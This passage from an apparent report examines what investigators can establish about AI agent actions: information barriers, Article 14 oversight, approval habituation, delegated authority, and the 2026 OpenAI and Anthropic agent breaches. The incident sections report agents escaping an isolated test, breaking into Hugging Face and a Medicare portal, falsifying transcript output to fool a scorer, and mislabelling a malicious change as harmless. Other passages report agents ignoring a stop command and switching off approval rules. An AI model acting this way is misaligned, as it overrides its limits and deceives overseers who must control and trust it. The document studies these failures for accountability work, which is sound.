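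A gray-box monitor combines the observed runs with such knowledge, usually obtained by analyzing the program's code. It returns "satisfied", "violated" or "?", and it is sound if every "satisfied" or "violated" is correct. Soundness alone doesn't make a monitor useful, since one that always returned "?" would be sound.

Stucki and colleagues tried this on data minimisation, the principle that a program should collect only data it uses. For example, the function *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* collects *y* and ignores it. Someone who observed only that *g*(1, 1) = 1 and *g*(1, 2) = 1 could not rule out that *y* matters for other values, but someone who read the code could. The ignored input violates data minimisation, but it is the result the bank would want, because the bank is trying to show that the bid made no difference.

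The opposite finding, that the program uses everything it collects, is harder to establish because the monitor can confirm it from observed runs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The method also requires code that an analysis tool can follow. But a language model processes text using billions of numerical parameters, none of which shows whether the model ignored the bid. Gray-box monitoring could still help with the ordinary software around the models, for example by establishing whether B can open A's folder.

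### Tracking what came from where

Information-flow tracking attaches a label to each piece of data and passes the label on to whatever the system makes from that data. FIDES, an agent system presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), gives a model's answer the labels of all the messages and tool descriptions the model received. The paper calls this sound but possibly "overly conservative".

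At the bank, conservative tracking would label everything A writes after 9.05 as inside information until somebody clears A's context. The same applies to B once it reads the overview. If the two agents then write sixty messages and only one message draws on the bid, all sixty carry the label. But if a message has no label, such as one from before 9.05, nothing in it can come from the bid, provided that the system tracks every channel. Unlike a search for code names, conservative tracking can therefore support the finding that no information passed.

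There are several ways to reduce the number of unnecessary labels:

- The agent can handle a document through a placeholder such as "file 17" without its text entering the model's context. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, reports that methods of this kind keep a deterministic guarantee. They suit an agent that forwards documents but not one that has to summarise them.
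- The system can work out which messages influenced an answer and generate the answer again from those alone. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* attributes this method to Siddiqui and colleagues and reports that the new answers were of comparable use. If the bid is not among the messages, the new answer can do without the label. The selection itself must not depend on the bid, however.
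- A second model can compare the outgoing text with the labelled records. FLOWSEAL, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, uses conservative tracking to find every record that a draft could derive from and gives these records to the checker. This helps it detect paraphrases and coded references, but the checker is also a language model and can be wrong.

Cai and colleagues tested how well software can find such flows afterwards. Their tool, NeuroTaint, reads an agent's full log, including the model's written reasoning and everything it stored in memory. It builds a graph of where each piece of content went and looks for similar wording or meaning. If it finds none, it removes or replaces the source and checks whether the agent would still have taken the same action.

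In one test case, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast in its memory and uses the figure in a report three days later. FIDES missed this flow because it lost its labels when the first session ended, whereas NeuroTaint had saved its own labels with the forecast.

On the team's benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. The comparison favours NeuroTaint somewhat, since the team built the benchmark around the three kinds of flow that the tool was designed to detect.

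These results are good enough to guide an investigation but not to replace one. If half of the 400 scenarios contained a flow, the figures would mean 187 flows found, 13 missed and about 16 false alarms among the 200 harmless cases. At the same rates, a bank checking 10,000 messages, ten of them leaks, would catch nine of the leaks but also flag about 800 harmless messages. A bank's harmless messages may be easier to recognise than those in the benchmark, but an attentive insider's leaks may be harder to detect, and the study does not cover messages hidden in innocent-looking text.

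Much of this research also has a different aim from protecting confidential information. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace evidence in agents, describes the goal as keeping untrusted data from influencing sensitive actions. NeuroTaint therefore looks for content that an attacker may have planted. The deal room's documents are trustworthy, but they must not get out. The same tracking can be used to follow confidential data out of the room, but a detection rate for planted instructions may not hold for a banker's secrets.

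### Running the agents again without the bid

The bank could also try to produce the missing run 2 by restoring Tuesday's prices and news, taking the bid out of the deal room and restarting the agents. It would have to rerun A as well as B, because A wrote the overview after reading the bid. Replacing the bid with one for a company in another industry would make a better comparison than leaving the deal room empty, since A could react to the missing documents.

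When outputs are random, one replay with the bid and one without it show very little. Suppose the bank runs the agents 100 times with the bid and 100 times without it, and B recommends pump makers in 45 of the runs with the bid and 30 of the runs without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence that the bid affects the recommendations. If the true rates were 33% and 30%, the bank would need about 3,800 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

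A result of 30 recommendations on both sides would not clear the bank either, because the true difference could still be up to about 13 percentage points in either direction. More runs would shrink this margin but not eliminate it, and B might have leaked the bid through something other than the recommendation the bank chose to count.

All these figures assume that the replay reproduces Tuesday's conditions. A month later, the model's provider may have withdrawn the version the bank used, and a web page B consulted may have changed. The bank can store the pages and prices, but it may be unable to store a model it rents. Even a perfect replay would measure only how the agents tend to behave, so the uncertainty about Tuesday's message would remain.

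### What a financial supervisor could conclude

Much depends on which evidence the supervisor happens to find.

| Evidence | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| B's message contains the random code name | Inside information reached the trading desk | Whether it came through A |
| Complete records show that nothing A produced after 9.05 could reach B | A's reading did not influence B's message | Whether there was an unrecorded channel |
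| B read A's overview, and its message is general | Influence was possible | Whether there was any |
| Replays with and without the bid give different results | The agents let the bid affect what traders receive | Whether it affected Tuesday's message |

Tuesday's case belongs in the third row. The supervisor could reasonably find that the bank had left a route open between the deal room and the trading desk. Other evidence might make a leak more or less likely, for example if B had recommended pump makers every week since January. But studying the stored texts could not prove whether "consider buying" resulted from a leak.

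The second row also has limits, because Janssen restricts his criterion to flows that a record can capture. He lists several that a record may miss, including flows through a model's internal state, tools whose workings nobody can inspect, the timing of messages, and a person who copies something from one screen to another. For example, if both agents used a model that the bank had trained on old deal documents, B could draw on those documents without receiving anything from A.

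A rule about access is much easier to verify. Kaptein and colleagues propose a control program outside the agents that keeps a shared record of which agents have opened which data. Once an agent has opened data on one side of a barrier, the program treats any action involving the other side as a violation. It needs the shared record because an agent's own path may not show what other agents have read. Under this rule, the bank would have blocked A's overview at 9.20, whether or not the bid had influenced it.

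Schneider observed that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter rule of this sort. This rule forbids some harmless messages, but it is a safety property, so a single run can show that an agent broke it. To check compliance, the supervisor needs to know what A opened, what A wrote afterwards and who could read what A wrote, and needs to confirm that the list of channels is complete.

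The bank would lose A's overview, even though the bid may not have influenced it. A third agent that cannot open the deal room and receives nothing from A could write the overview instead. The supervisor could then check that agent's permissions rather than work out what A would have written if it had never read the bid.

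## Can anyone show that a person could have intervened and that the agent had authority?

An investigator is more likely to be able to answer these two questions than the one about the bank's information barrier. Whether the recruiter could have stopped Friday's rejections and whether the agent still had authority to send them depend largely on circumstances that someone can record at the time, such as when the emails appeared on her screen. But many logs omit these circumstances, and even a recorded approval may not show that a person made the decision.

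### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly a rule about design. The European Commission's official page, *Article 14*, begins its summary with the duty to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces paragraph 3, which provides for two kinds of oversight measures. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as the ten-minute delay before the emails leave, or identify one for the deployer to carry out, such as having a trained recruiter watch the screen. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

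Paragraph 4 requires the system to enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it, detect anomalies and interrupt it. Point (e), as quoted on the website humanoversaight in *Article 14*, specifies interruption through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a safe halt.

During use, much depends on the employer. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

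In the conformity assessment, the software firm can press the stop button and confirm that no emails go out. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from checklists, with items such as "There is a stop button", to experiments on whether oversight works in a particular setting. The recruitment agent could easily pass the checklist. An experiment might show, more usefully, that seven in ten recruiters stop a faulty batch in time. But neither test could show whether this recruiter was at her desk at 11.48 on Friday.

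The stop button also has to work whatever the model does. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. This is a good reason to put the stop function in the mail gateway.

### How much time is enough?

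The intervention window is the time from when a person receives notice of an action to when the action takes irreversible effect. A reasonable condition for calling it usable is that it exceeds the time the person needs to read the notice, decide and act:

*t*(effect) − *t*(notice) > *t*(read) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act)

Suppose the recruiter needs 90 seconds to review a rejection. If the employer changed the settings so that the notice appeared two seconds before the email left, she would not have enough time to review the rejection and intervene, even if the button worked perfectly.

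Too many notices have the same effect. A reviewer with 1,200 requests in an eight-hour day has 24 seconds for each. If she needs 90 seconds for each, she can review only 320. If the software waits for her approval, the other 880 actions are still waiting at the end of the day, and the employer needs four reviewers to keep up. If the software goes ahead unless she objects, as the recruitment agent does, those 880 actions take effect unreviewed.

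On Friday, the recruiter had ten minutes for 26 emails, or 23 seconds each. At her usual pace, she could have reviewed six. The button cancels the whole batch, so she could have pressed it after finding one bad email, or just to gain time. If she was at her screen, she could have stopped the emails but could not have reviewed them all. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*, so an authority would probably want to know whether she could review the emails as well as whether she could stop them.

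To make a finding about that morning, the authority would need a record of four things.

| What the record has to show | Suitable evidence from Friday | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the notice | The batch appeared on the recruiter's screen at 11.48 while she was logged in | Somebody or something else was using her account |
| What information the notice contained | A copy of the screen, with the emails and any summaries she could open | The screen left out what mattered, such as the source of a summary |
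| What powers the person held | Her role allowed her to cancel the batch, and the button worked | Her manager had told her never to delay rejections |
| How long the person had | The times of the notice and of sending, and the other requests waiting for her | She was on the phone until 11.57 |

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of people who use the agent OpenClaw, quotes a user who ran it on a machine without a screen and reported that "the approval dialogs never actually appear". A log could show that such an agent had asked for approval even though nobody had received the request.

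*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions went through without a prompt, for example because users had switched prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves any code hidden in the file.

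### What people do when an agent asks for approval

Several experiments from 2026 measured how well people catch bad requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of which violated the user's original instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a harmless-looking file that it built from the full invoice data. Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of information.

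| What the participants saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the action's overall consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

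More information was clearly associated with fewer unsafe approvals. It is less certain that stating the consequence helped, because the adjusted difference from the chronological log could range from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. For violations that depended on several linked steps, such as how the sick-leave note came to affect the ranking, both groups approved 7 of 30.

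A reviewer with 24 seconds per request has less time than the typical participant took with either of the two fuller displays, so an employer that gives reviewers more information but no more time may gain little.

Participants in this study may have been unusually alert, since every second request was bad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment closer to ordinary work, in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent and each saw one dangerous command among the usual requests. Of these testers, 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

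Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most manual approvals with that automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. But the decline within sessions suggests that reviewers pay less attention to the thousandth request of the day than to the tenth, even if they have 24 seconds for each.

Yan studied 113 people outside the software industry who supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action spent about 142 seconds in total, or eight seconds per action, and approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the task. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, because a user may extend a task. For example, most participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. About a third let the assistant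 read private messages, which is harder to explain as extending the task.

A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the actions outside the task that the assistant asked about.

Evidence from real work points in the same direction. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. The reviewers may have become careless or the agents may have improved, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

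The median time between submission and review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests spent longer in the queue. An authority should therefore not treat a long interval before an approval as evidence of careful reading. A very short interval is more informative, because it can rule out careful reading. If the recruiter had approved all 26 emails two seconds after they appeared, she clearly would not have read them, though she might well have had the opportunity.

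People may be paying attention to an agent even if they refuse few of its requests. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an earlier usage study, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks. Article 14 does not require approval of every step, so watching and interrupting could satisfy it, provided the interruptions take effect. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on with another approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

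### Who gave the approval?

An approval in a log usually identifies an account, which can reveal little about the person behind it. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) gives an example from Bashi AI, a London start-up where Manji is technical lead. The company requires someone other than the author to approve each change to its main code. From 3 to 16 October 2026, all 263 changes by people or coding agents met this rule, according to the records. For 71 of them (27%), an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account.

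Manji had made some of the decisions behind the 71 changes himself and let an agent pass them on, while leaving others to the agent. He kept no record of which were which. If he cannot tell from the records two weeks later, an outside auditor cannot either. The study covers one small company and its author was examining his own practice, but the problem is not specific to software. If the recruiter had let an assistant agent clear her notices, Friday's log would look the same as if she had cleared them herself.

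The record also left out conditions that people had attached to their approvals. An engineer approved two changes on condition that somebody fixed a misleading figure, but the platform recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes went ahead without the fix.

### Was the authority valid when the agent used it?

Under Janssen's conditions for delegated authority, a grant must cover the act and nobody may have revoked it. Both conditions must hold at the moment the agent uses the authority. In a variation on Friday's run, the agent acts under a hiring manager's mandate to fill the vacancy. The head of personnel withdraws the mandate after the agent has planned the rejections but before it sends them.

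| Time | Event | Mandate | Register of mandates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.45 | The agent plans the rejections and checks the register | Valid | Valid |
| 11.50 | The head of personnel withdraws the mandate by phone | Withdrawn | Valid |
| 11.58 | The agent sends the emails | Withdrawn | Valid |
| 12.05 | An assistant enters the withdrawal | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |

The check at 11.45 cannot establish what was true at 11.58. Checking again just before sending is better practice, but here a second check would have found the outdated entry and let the emails through. To reconstruct what happened, an investigator would need evidence of the phone call. There may also be a legal question about whether a withdrawal takes effect at the time of the call, when it is entered in the register or when the manager learns of it.

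In this case the log entry for 11.58 would correctly read "permitted", because the account and its settings allowed the emails. But the entry establishes only this technical permission. Legal authority depends on what the responsible people had decided.

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a junior underwriter who approves cover for property worth $8.2 million. The software accepts the approval because the underwriter has access, but the insurer's rules allow only a senior colleague to approve a sum of that size. Manji reports a real case in which an agent told to do research and take no action merged two code changes. The platform allowed the merges because the agent was working through an account that had the right to make them.

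Authority becomes harder to trace when it passes through a second agent. Suppose the hiring manager allows the first agent to reject applicants for one vacancy until noon. The first agent hands the emails to a mail agent, whose password works for all applicants until six o'clock. If the mail agent writes to an applicant for a different vacancy at 11.55, or to one of the right applicants at 12.10, the software will allow the email even though the hiring manager's permission doesn't cover it.

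The mail agent cannot receive more authority than the first agent had. Its authority therefore covers one vacancy and ends at noon, even if its password allows more. The first agent must also have had the right to pass the task on, and if the manager withdraws the mandate, the withdrawal must reach the mail agent in time. An investigator needs a record of each of these steps. If both agents use the manager's account, the log may not show which one sent the email.

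### When an approval outlives its facts

An approval can also become outdated without anyone revoking it. Bhadane and colleagues describe an agent that may approve insurance claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but the claim is now above the agent's limit.

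They propose a control program that keeps the approval separate from what they call an allowance, the permission to carry out the action now. The program works in four steps:

1. It stores every fact and rule on which the approval relied, such as the amount of $4,800 and the limit of $5,000.
2. When one of these changes, it cancels the allowance. The old approval stays unusable even if the amount later returns to $4,800.
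3. It applies the current rules to the new facts and decides whether to allow, pause or refuse the action, or to refer it to a person.
4. Immediately before the action, it checks the allowance again, and no new information can enter between this check and the action.

The same could happen in the recruitment run. Two of the forty diplomas were unconfirmed when the agent drafted the rejections. If the diploma service had confirmed one of them at 11.55, the recruiter's approval would have been based on outdated information, although her authority had not changed. A reviewer could not detect this from a log that recorded only her approval.

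To test the design, Bhadane and colleagues wrote 42 cases, 27 with failures and 15 without, and replayed each one through two versions of the program. One version checked an approval only once, and the other used the four steps.

| Result | One check only | Checks again after changes |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated approvals identified, out of 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Actions that took effect although the final facts ruled them out, out of 23 | 15 | 1 |
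| Actions referred to a person, out of 43 | 5 | 14 |
| Harmless cases held up unnecessarily, out of 15 | 0 | 1 |

The zero in the first row was guaranteed because the researchers designed the simpler version not to check again. They acknowledge that an ordinary program that checks the rules just before each action would catch many of the same changes. The cases contain no real agents or companies, and two of the four researchers use email addresses at runctrl.ai, a vendor in this field. The test shows that the design does what its designers intended, but not how well it would work in an insurance company.

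The program's guarantee also holds only if every relevant change reaches its log before the agent acts. The head of personnel's phone call at 11.50 did not, so the program would have allowed the emails to be sent. It would still give an investigator a list of the facts and rules behind the decision, which is much more informative than the word "permitted". Referrals also nearly tripled in the test, and each one takes time from a reviewer who may have only 24 seconds for the next.

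### Giving agents identities of their own

Research on access control already covers parts of this problem. In 2014, the US standards institute NIST published a guide to attribute-based access control, which decides whether a person or program may carry out an operation based on attributes such as their role. Park and Sandhu's usage control, from 2004, can keep checking the conditions while access continues. Bhadane and colleagues object that both concern access to an operation. An agent may still have the right to use the payment function after the decision to pay a particular claim has become invalid.

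A 2025 proposal by South and colleagues for authenticated delegation to AI agents can supply logged data on an agent's identity and authority. In the mail agent's case, an investigator could use this data to see which agent had acted and for whom, but not that the head of personnel had changed her mind on the phone.

The action a person approves may also differ from the one the software carries out, which Wang calls approval laundering. Hossain and colleagues therefore tie each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient, and their program checks again if any of these change. If the recruiter approved 26 emails and the agent then rewrote one, she would have to approve the new text.

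Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting approvals only if they come from accounts that only people can use. An agent's own note that a person made the decision would be weak evidence, because the agent can write it whether or not it is true. He also recommends denying agents access to the settings that control them. At his company, agents had switched the approval rule off, merged changes and switched it back on.

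### Does Article 14 require evidence for each action?

In *Article 14 at runtime*, Sirkkavaara argues that the system should record whether it permitted each consequential action, refused it or referred it to a person, and why. Without such evidence, he says, outsiders have only the deployer's word that the design works, which he calls "governance-by-affidavit".

In the same discussion, Wehrung puts design first and reads the article as also requiring a justification for every power an organisation gives an agent. He fears that checking every action would become permanent advance clearance, and that the checking software could itself become a black box. The two men end closer to agreement than they began, and Wehrung describes design and runtime evidence as layers of the same system.

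The wording of Article 14 favours the design reading. The article regulates how providers build systems, lets them choose between built-in measures and measures for the deployer, and requires those measures to be proportionate. Sirkkavaara writes that Article 14 obliges deployers to enable effective oversight, but deployers' main duties are in Article 26. A provider could probably comply with Article 14 without proving that someone could have intervened in every run.

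An employer that has to answer for what happened on Friday needs evidence from the run itself. A well-designed button and training make it more likely that the recruiter could have intervened, but they don't establish that she had the notice, power and time to do so. Since Article 14 ties oversight to risk, it seems reasonable to keep this evidence only for actions that are hard to undo. The recruitment software would then store the four items from the table for each batch of rejections, but not for each CV the agent opens.

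## What did investigators of the 2026 agent incidents manage to establish?

In 2026, agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems, although nobody had asked them to. Investigators then had to reconstruct the agents' execution paths from whatever records existed. They could usually establish what the agents had done, at least where they had the agents' own records. Finding out whose agents were responsible was harder, and finding out why the agents had acted as they did was harder still.

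### How two companies found the same intruder

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July, agents entered its production systems and copied four private code repositories, among other things. The company cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but did not know which model was behind them. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

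The agents were OpenAI's. The company had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws, in an environment that it meant to keep isolated from the internet. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes how it found out:

- On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. Nobody yet saw a connection with Hugging Face.
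- On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

A shared credential is strong evidence, much like the random code name in the bank example. But some of the credentials the agents used were publicly available online, so another attacker could have had them too. The case became much stronger when Hugging Face reported finding the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its own investigation. Investigators therefore needed records from both companies to identify the agents.

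OpenAI could have noticed the problem sooner. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the server had failed, staff found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

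These records help show whether a person could have intervened. On 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, people at OpenAI had a notice and considered stopping the run, but they did not understand what they had found. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages.

### Six days with the agents' transcripts

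METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff to OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on the six days they spent there between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They could question researchers and request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes a removal.

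The investigators' two main sources were a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

| Finding | How the investigators reached it | What stayed uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files | They counted the entries on the main board | Agents also communicated elsewhere |
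| About 700 of these agents took part in the attack | They traced messages to transcripts and had AI agents classify the activity | The classifications may contain errors |
| About 95% of the agents used an internal research model and 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol | They identified the model behind each transcript | A small share of the activity may have come from other models |
| Agents found working credentials on 10 July and entered production systems on 11 July | They reconstructed the times of individual actions | The times may be slightly wrong |

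The first set of about 285 transcripts was a poor basis for these findings because OpenAI had selected it by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts selected this way can show how the attack worked but not what share of agents took part. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts that it had found by searching for use of the message board. Some of these were already in the first set. The investigators say the later visits led them to expand and revise their report significantly.

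To check how complete this larger set was, the investigators picked 100 of the board's messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 cannot prove that nothing important is missing, because even if they had traced all 100 messages, up to 3% of the board's messages could still have come from agents outside the set.

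The transcripts also lacked a timestamp for each action. OpenAI considered it infeasible to recover the timestamps with the time and computing power available, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact timestamps. The estimates are good enough to put the events of four days in order, but they might not be precise enough to determine whether an agent acted before or after someone withdrew its authority.

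Many transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do much of the reading and then checked samples of its work. The model missed a large amount of data when drafting one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, one agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as harmless diagnostics, and the model's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

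These weaknesses are serious for a percentage based on hundreds of automated classifications, but they matter less for a single action that a person can look up in the transcript and compare with Hugging Face's records. The investigation also did not cover the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation, or the accuracy of the company's technical report.

### Records that the agents had changed

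The agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts, which gave them a reason to tamper with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had made a tool call look different from what happened. In one, a command should have returned "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST".

All the changes the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. They found no agent that had used the method to hide a larger operation or successfully edited its transcript afterwards. They could not rule out either, because a well-hidden change would be hard to find.

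OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, saying that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts. OpenAI may mean different logs, or it may not count small tests, but the investigators assumed that a scorer checking for cheating would have read transcripts like theirs.

A tamper-evident log would not have solved this problem, because the output was already false when the software logged it. To detect the false output, an investigator needs a second record that the agent could not influence, such as the log of the server that received the command.

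Ordinary repairs can also destroy evidence. When OpenAI switched to a new internal server on 6 July, the messages on the old board disappeared from the service. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. Many later transcripts had small gaps, partly because the agents' working environments restarted during the run.

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records corrections to published accounts on several points, including how confidently one account had linked the attack to answer keys. He argues that such corrections are useful if they are dated, because readers can then see what an organisation knew at each point. The corrections also give courts a reason to be careful with a company's first statement.

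### Can written reasoning show why an agent acted?

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents behind the attack had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass the test. OpenAI's August report gives a similar explanation. Wijk and colleagues instead concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked. Many already had a way of producing the required answer but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

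This finding comes from the text that the models wrote before acting. The investigators had an AI agent classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could give more than one reason, and 97 mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. When the classifier had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30.

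The two explanations therefore overlap. OpenAI's may fit a sizeable minority of the agents, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely, so the investigation did not prove a single motive for all 700.

An agent's written reasoning is good evidence of what information it had. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra" before it continued, which shows that the limits of its task were in the text it was working with. An investigator can conclude this without deciding whether the agent sincerely meant anything by the sentence.

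The model's written reasoning is much weaker evidence of what caused an action, because it is also model output, and the model might have taken the same action after writing something else. Replays with and without a piece of information, as in the bank example, could have shown how often that information changed what the model did. The investigators could not run such replays with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

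The absence of written reasoning is even weaker evidence, because a model can act without writing down every consideration, and the investigators' scans relied on a model that might have overlooked relevant passages. The scans found very little writing about how to avoid detection by people. They also found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person to what was happening, and none in which it tried to.

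The agents' reasoning is worth taking seriously in this case because they put considerable effort into falsifying their recorded actions but seemed uninterested in falsifying their reasoning. They may not have expected the scorer to read it, though the investigators were not sure. A model that expects someone to read its reasoning might falsify that too. Developers have also said that newer models are harder to monitor, so future investigators may learn less from the models' reasoning.

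Outsiders cannot check all of the evidence either, because OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only thirty passages of reasoning verbatim and the rest are paraphrased. Readers can still follow the argument, but a court would want the original passages.

Many legal findings don't depend on the agents' motive. Investigators don't need to know whether the agents wanted test solutions or information about the scorer to determine whether private code left Hugging Face.

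### What happened at the Medicare portal

The public knows much less about an earlier breach in Australia. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for information on medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, it was not publicly known how the agent got in or what it had written.

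OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing its models' behaviour. On 10 September, it emailed a mailbox that researchers normally use to report security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity authority, on 15 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken too long to notify the government, and said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that point to delays and worries in Canberra too.

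OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. On its own, the reliability of that finding depends on how complete the company's records were. The deputy prime minister's statement that the portal holds aggregated statistics and no individual patient records, quoted in BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, is a better reason to believe it. If he is right, the agent could not have found patient records there by any path, though this would not establish what it did on other systems.

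Reports also differ on the setting of the breach, which TechRadar describes as an internal evaluation and BOL News as a training exercise. TechRadar mentions three other government systems that may have been affected, but officials told BOL News that the agent had used three other websites only for information it was allowed to see. A forensic investigation was still under way when these reports appeared, so the version that seems more recent is not necessarily correct.

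Anthropic investigated its own agents and disclosed the results on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that two named Claude models and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, with the earliest breach in April. The company established which models were responsible, but outsiders had to rely largely on its account of its own records.

### Would the logs still have existed?

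The AI Act will require logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. That rule did not apply to these incidents, but it is a useful comparison.

| Event | Later step | Delay | Days left of a six-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems, 11 July | OpenAI links the attack to its agents, 20 July | 9 days | 174 |
| The same | OpenAI discloses its role, 21 July | 10 days | 173 |
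| Agent enters the Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI discovers the breach, 11 August | 54 days | 129 |
| The same | OpenAI notifies Services Australia, 10 September | 84 days | 99 |
| Earliest Anthropic breach, some time in April | Anthropic discloses the breaches, 30 July | 91–120 days | 63–92 |

All these delays would have left investigators some time to obtain the logs. But unless an authority can have records preserved at once, it needs that time to find out which ones exist and request them. If OpenAI had kept its logs of the Medicare run for only six months, it could have deleted them on 18 December, less than three months after the breach became public.

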